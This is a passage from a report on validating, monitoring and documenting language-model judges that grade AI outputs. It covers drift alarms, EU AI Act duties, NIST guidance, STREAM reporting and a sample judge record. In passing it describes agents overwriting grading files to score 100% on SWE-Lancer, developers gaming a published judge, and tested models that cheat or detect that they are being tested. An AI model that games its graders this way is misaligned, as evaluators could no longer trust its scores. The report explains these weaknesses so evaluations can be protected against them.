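Suppose the repaired judge agrees with staff on 180 of the 200 fixed answers, and a change then lowers its underlying agreement rate from 90% to 85%. The simplest alarm counts disagreements and treats each rerun as a new sample. An unchanged judge would average 20 disagreements and would trigger an alarm set at 28 in about 4% of checks. The worse judge would average 30, but about 32% of checks would find fewer than 28 disagreements and miss the decline.

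| Items | Alarm at | False alarms per check | Chance of noticing a fall to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 disagreements | 2% | 21% |
| 200 | 28 | 4% | 68% |
| 375 | 48 | 5% | 90% |
| 480 | 60 | 4% | 95% |

These figures also apply to the fresh human sample. For the fixed set, the firm can do better by looking at which verdicts changed. Suppose 12 verdicts that used to match the staff's now differ, and two that used to differ now match. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 12 or more of the 14 would be losses of agreement less than 1% of the time. This is the one-sided form of McNemar's test, which tests only for a fall in agreement. If the new judge typically changes verdicts at these rates, the test will detect the fall about 83% of the time with 200 items. Yang and colleagues compared judges with the two-sided form, which tests for a change in either direction.

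That advantage disappears if the judge often gives different verdicts on the same item. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items even at temperature zero. At about that rate of change between runs, McNemar's test would detect the fall only about half the time. The firm should run the unchanged judge several times at the start to measure this noise. If the noise is high, taking the majority verdict of several runs should help.

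Frequent checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 4% false-alarm rate, twelve independent monthly checks have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. To reduce that chance to about 5% a year and still notice the fall 90% of the time, the simple alarm would need roughly 650 items. Li found that repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation, a common practice, produced false alarms in 75% of streams of assistant responses in which nothing had changed.

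Li instead uses a running total that a firm can check as often as it likes. In a version adapted to the retailer, the total starts at 1, and the judge regrades items drawn at random from the fixed set, one at a time. Each disagreement with the staff multiplies the total by 1.5, and each agreement multiplies it by 0.944. While the judge disagrees on 10% of items, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If disagreement rises to 15%, the total will typically reach 20 after about 250 regradings.

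In Li's experiments, a method of this kind with 200 fixed items, one regraded for every five new answers, detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on assistant responses and 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took about 500 new answers. With 50 fixed items and one regraded for every 20 new answers, the method detected the switch in only 7% of runs.

### Whether monitoring uses up the saving

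Firms use judges to save labour, and constant checking could cancel that saving. Kleinkop and colleagues found that rewriting the prompt as soon as errors rose usually worked better than rewriting it on a schedule. But their software immediately received a human score for every turn, and a firm with that many human scores wouldn't need a judge. Judge calls can also be expensive, and in one test in *Beyond Leaderboards* they cost more than twice as much as the task they were checking.

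For the retailer, rerunning the fixed set takes 200 judge calls and no new human marking, so nearly all the work is in the fresh samples. Marking every answer for ten releases would take 10,000 markings. Reviewing 130 verdicts per release and repeating the 200-answer validation each time would take 3,300. If the firm validated the judge at the start and again only when triggered, say twice in ten releases, the total would be 1,900. But a 90% chance of detecting a five-point fall at every release would require 375 fresh answers each time, or 5,050 markings in all, about half as many as marking every answer.

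Supporters of proportionate rigour would reserve that last level of checking for judges whose mistakes could do serious harm, such as the judge for the medical assistant. For a judge that only tests daily prompt changes, an engineer could just rerun the planted-error test whenever the judge's model or instructions change.

Teams whose judges run on the same hosted model could also share the monitoring for updates. Each team would still need some marked items of its own, because a model can fail as a judge on one task and still work on another. The Mistral version that gave nearly every research proposal the same score could still tell good code from bad.

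## What has to be documented and monitored

A firm can notice that its judge has changed only if it recorded which version it tested, on which answers, and with what result. EU law requires some developers to keep parts of this record. Official guidance goes further but is voluntary, and developers differ widely in what they publish.

### EU law

The EU's AI Act requires documentation from providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The retailer's assistant probably falls into neither category, but the company that supplies its language model is a general-purpose model provider.

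The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document, among other things and where relevant, how they obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned their training data. A provider that labelled the data with a model would therefore have to describe that procedure, but the annex doesn't require the provider to measure how often the labels were wrong.

The annex also covers judges by implication. The provider must describe its testing procedures, explain why its metrics are appropriate, and keep test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. It also needs a plan for evaluating the system after release. If a judge produced the accuracy figure, an honest provider would say so in the description, but a provider could sign a report of 93% accuracy without having checked the judge. Requiring a signature may still help, because it gives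 the signer a reason to ask how the figure was produced.

According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

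One part of the form concerns training "directly on the outputs of another AI model", which includes AI feedback in reinforcement learning, such as rewards from a language model. The provider must name the other model if it is a general-purpose model on the market, and otherwise describe it. However, the Commission excludes models that only "clean or enrich data", for example by adding descriptions to images.

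If a developer used a labelling model like the retailer's to select training conversations, the tags would seem to count as enrichment, so the developer could reasonably leave the model out of its summary. If the same model instead chose the better of two answers for reinforcement learning, the developer would have to name it. The Commission's distinction makes some sense because the summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others find out whether a developer used their data.

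Even so, the summary could help people check a judge. If it lists a model as a source of training data, and a separate test report lists the same model as the judge, anyone who reads both will know to look for preference leakage.

The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also sets out how developers of the most advanced models should test them. The code is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

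Internal validity means that the result is right for the test itself and isn't caused by a fault in how the developer ran it. A score from a judge that passes three-quarters of wrong answers would fail that requirement. External validity means that the result carries over to real use. Reproducibility means that somebody else could obtain the same result, and they would need the judge's version and instructions to do so. A developer that follows the code therefore has good reason to validate and document its judges.

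| Auxiliary model | Annex IV (high-risk systems) | Training-data summary (general-purpose models) | Appendix 3 of the code (most advanced models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that scores tests | Implied by testing procedures | Missed | Implied by validity and reproducibility |
| Model that supplies rewards | Implied by training methods | Named, as "AI feedback" | Missed, unless it also scores tests |
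| Model that tags or cleans data | Implied by labelling and cleaning | Excluded | Missed |
| Filter for illegal content | Implied by data cleaning | Named, as "model-based classifiers" | Missed |

None of the three sets a maximum error rate for an auxiliary model.

### Official guidance

The International Network's July 2026 guidance is more specific about judges. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests of what models can do, and it doesn't cover tests of safeguards, agents or how models tend to behave. It recommends validating the judge against people and keeping its logs, along with several other practices that would help the retailer.

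The first is to give a reason for automating grading. Automation pushes evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score. The retailer's judge can check whether an answer gives the right return period more easily than whether it calmed an angry customer, so a firm that automated all its grading might stop measuring whether answers calm customers.

The network also wants evaluators to document every revision of a test, including what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. If the retailer's pass rate rises from 88% to 93% the week somebody rewrites the marking scheme, this log is the quickest way to tell whether the assistant improved.

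Evaluators should also tune their tests on separate data from the data they use for the final result. The network suggests starting with 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. For the retailer's 200 marked answers, that would leave 40 to 60 for the final check of the judge. Only two to four of those answers would be wrong, which is far too few to measure specificity. The network notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more than the percentages.

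Evaluators increasingly use language models to scan long transcripts for cheating or for signs that the tested model has detected that it is being tested. The network also recommends validating these scanners, like judges, against human labels on a representative sample. If a scanner missed most cheating, a model that cheats would appear honest, and its scores would not look unusual enough to prompt a check.

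The guidance sets no minimum sample size or level of agreement for validating a judge, so an evaluator who compared 20 of the judge's verdicts with a colleague's could claim to have followed it.

It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US document that describes voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. NIST announced the first public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The network was still citing the draft in July.

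The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) used a judge model when testing whether language models steered homebuyers of different races towards different homes. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a response from 18 civil rights and civil society organisations, draws partly on that experience. NFHA found that the whole test could break if the vendor withdrew the judge model, and it wants evaluators to document in advance how they would replace a judge. When its staff read the raw data, they also found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

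The organisations want stricter standards for high-stakes uses such as lending and healthcare. NIST seems unlikely to write detailed rules for judges into an international standard soon. In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a proposal to the standards body ISO, the agency planned to define validity, reliability and possibly measurement error, but not to prescribe methods, because the field is changing too quickly.

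### Reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets more precise rules for reporting tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. It draws on advice from 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Three of its 28 items concern model graders, and each has a minimum requirement and a requirement for full credit.

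| Item | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name the grader's base model | Describe any fine-tuning or other changes |
| Process | Describe the rubric and instructions | Share an example prompt, with redactions if needed, and explain how repeated scores become one |
| Validation | State whether the developer compared the grader with experts, with another grader or with nothing | Give a measure of agreement and say how much of the test it covers, or explain why there was no comparison |

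Developers document human graders similarly, describing their qualifications, their instructions and how well they agreed with one another. This comes close to the position that a judge should meet the same standard as a human rater. The standard for a model grader is looser than for the main model, whose exact version developers must state. A name such as "Gemini 2.5" meets the minimum for a grader, although an undated name wouldn't show whether the vendor had since updated the model.

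McCaslin and colleagues also give example wording for a good report, in which three experts with doctorates in microbiology regraded 192 of 1,920 responses and their scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with the grader's. That is a decent sample, but correlation can't show whether a grader is too strict. Suppose a developer decides that a score below 60% rules out a dangerous ability, and the grader marks every response ten points too low. A model that deserves 65% would score 55%, and the developer would wrongly rule out the ability, even though the grader's scores correlated perfectly with the experts'. A developer should therefore also report the average difference between the grader's scores and the experts'.

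STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, and McCaslin and colleagues state that it doesn't measure the test's quality. A developer who never validated the grader can still get full credit for explaining why. Comparing the grader with another model also counts as validation, even though two models often make the same mistakes.

The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. It covers tests in which AI agents carry out tasks such as fixing software or booking flights. Under the checklist, anyone who uses a language model as a judge needs evidence of its accuracy and its agreement with people and with itself, and must design the judge to resist gaming. If a flaw is unavoidable, the benchmark's developers should estimate how much it affects the scores.

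When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven had faulty methods for deciding whether an agent had succeeded. None met every reporting requirement, and eight were published without acknowledging weaknesses in their design or implementation. WebArena was the only one of the ten that used an LLM judge, and the judge had not been validated. It accepted an empty reply when the right response was that the task had no answer. This error and loose text matching together inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

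Graders without a language model caused larger errors. On the airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The grader counted an unchanged database as success on requests the agent was meant to refuse. In SWE-Lancer, a software test, an agent could overwrite the files that graded it and score 100% without doing the work. STREAM's questions about model graders wouldn't apply to either case, so a firm should keep a record for every grader, even one that is only a few lines of code.

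### What developers publish

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied to one test, but 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 items and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

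The three companies were among the most open at the time. Their reports came out before STREAM, so newer reports may do better. The companies could learn from one another, since 16 of the 23 items in the combined comparison were partly or fully met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what result would have changed the report's conclusion.

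Small differences in scoring method can change what readers conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. When the test's designers later used their recommended format, in which a model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but readers could not have known that this format hid an improvement. A lenient judge that passes nearly everything can also hide an improvement.

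OpenAI was clearer about another test, ProtocolQA, which it changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. That kind of change also requires a grader that can interpret the answers.

Benchmark and research papers range from no validation to fairly complete error rates:

| Work | How people checked the model's verdicts | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
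| WebArena | No validation | Nothing about the judge's errors |
| *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* | One author sorted 50 cases and agreed on 39 | A rough agreement rate |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | People agreed on 186 of 200 responses, and 13 of the 14 disagreements went the same way | That the reported rates of harm are too low |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | People checked 600 responses, which gave both error rates and miss rates by topic | A corrected jailbreak rate |

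The two error rates are much more useful than agreement alone. Suppose the leaderboard reports that 20% of attacks on a model succeeded. If readers knew only that the evaluator agrees with people 89% of the time, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% (if every mistake is a false alarm) to 31% (if every mistake is a miss). With the evaluator's published sensitivity (76.4%) and false-alarm rate (2.3%), a reader can instead apply the Rogan–Gladen correction:

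$$\frac{0.20 - 0.023}{0.764 - 0.023} \approx 0.24$$

The best estimate is 24%, provided the evaluator's error rates are the same on this model as on the 600 responses. The developer can publish the second error rate without any more labelling, since the same human labels produce both.

### How much of a judge to publish

Openness helps outsiders find mistakes. Zhu and colleagues chose their ten benchmarks from those with public code, and found faults that would have been much harder to detect from the scores alone. But anyone with the judge can also use it to choose answers that it will pass, or to train a model to produce them.

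With the judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and a model that is right 60% of the time, an honest developer who submits one answer per question scores 66%. Another developer has the published judge mark up to five attempts at each question and submits the first that passes. If the attempts are independent, all five fail on only about 0.5% of questions (0.34⁵), so this developer scores 99.5%, though only about 82% of the submitted answers are correct. Selecting answers this way raises accuracy by about 22 percentage points but raises the score by more than 33. Training directly against the judge could widen the gap between score and accuracy.

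A developer that owns the judge can tune its system to it even if the judge is kept secret from outsiders. The retailer's engineers can see the judge's instructions and the answers it fails, so they could use both to tune the assistant. Secrecy helps mainly when developers compete on somebody else's benchmark.

A benchmark's owner can publish some details, such as error rates, with little risk. A developer who knows that a judge misses 10% of wrong answers still doesn't know which ones. The name of the judge's base model is somewhat more useful to a developer who wants to game the benchmark, but readers need it to check for self-preference and preference leakage. The exact prompt and a list of known failures carry the most risk. For example, a developer who learns that the judge accepts wrong fees in friendly answers can exploit that to raise a model's score.

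McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out of the public report any details that could help somebody build a weapon, provided the developers show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. A benchmark's owner could do the same with the judge's prompt and unrepaired faults, then publish both when it retires the judge.

The owner should also have people mark a random sample of each model's answers, chosen so that developers can't predict which ones will be marked. With 100 marked answers, the developer who scored 99.5% would get about 82%, give or take eight points, and the gap would be obvious. With this check, a benchmark's owner can safely publish far more of its judge. Without it, hiding the prompt only slows a determined developer down, since anyone who can submit answers repeatedly can use the scores to work out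 what kinds of answers the judge scores highly.

### A record for the retailer's judge

The retailer has no reason to publish its judge's prompt, but its own staff need the details on one page. This is what the record might look like after the firm repaired the judge and tested it on the fixed set of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Marks the assistant's answers pass or fail before a release. Staff must not use it to label training data. |
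| Version | The vendor's model dated 14 September 2026, at temperature zero |
| Prompt | Marking scheme 4 and the current returns policy, both attached |
| Reference labels | Two support staff marked all 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. Of the wrong answers, 40 came from real use and staff planted 60. |
| Overall accuracy | Passes 90 of 100 correct answers and fails 90 of 100 wrong ones |
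| Wrong answers caught, by topic | Returns 33 of 40, deliveries 33 of 35, other 24 of 25 |
| Wrong answers caught, by source | Real 34 of 40, planted 56 of 60 |
| Meaning of the score | If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the judge should pass about 82% of its answers (plausible range 75% to 86%). |
| Known failures | Sometimes passes a friendly, detailed answer that gets a fee wrong |
| Monitoring | Monthly rerun of the fixed set, with an alarm at 28 disagreements. Staff mark a fresh random sample each quarter. |
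| Logs | Every answer and verdict, with the date and the versions of the judge and marking scheme |
| If the vendor withdraws the model | Staff mark a random sample for each release until a replacement passes the same tests. |
| Owner and reviewer | The head of support quality owns the judge. An engineer from outside the assistant's team reviews it and can stop its use. |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or earlier after an alarm or a change to the model, prompt or policy |

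The judge catches 83% of wrong answers about returns, compared with 94% for deliveries. The returns figure is based on only 40 wrong answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 91%, and staff should add more of these before the next review. The judge also did slightly worse on real mistakes than on planted ones, which is another reason for caution.

Without the entry on what the score means, the repair could lead the firm to reject a good assistant. The old judge passed 93% of the assistant's answers. The repaired judge catches more wrong answers but fails one correct answer in ten, so it would pass only about 85%. Under the 90% rule, the firm would block the release and its engineers would look for a fault in the assistant. Staff who read the record would know to expect a lower score. Because 85% falls within the uncertain range, they should mark a random sample of 200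 answers and base the release decision on those marks.
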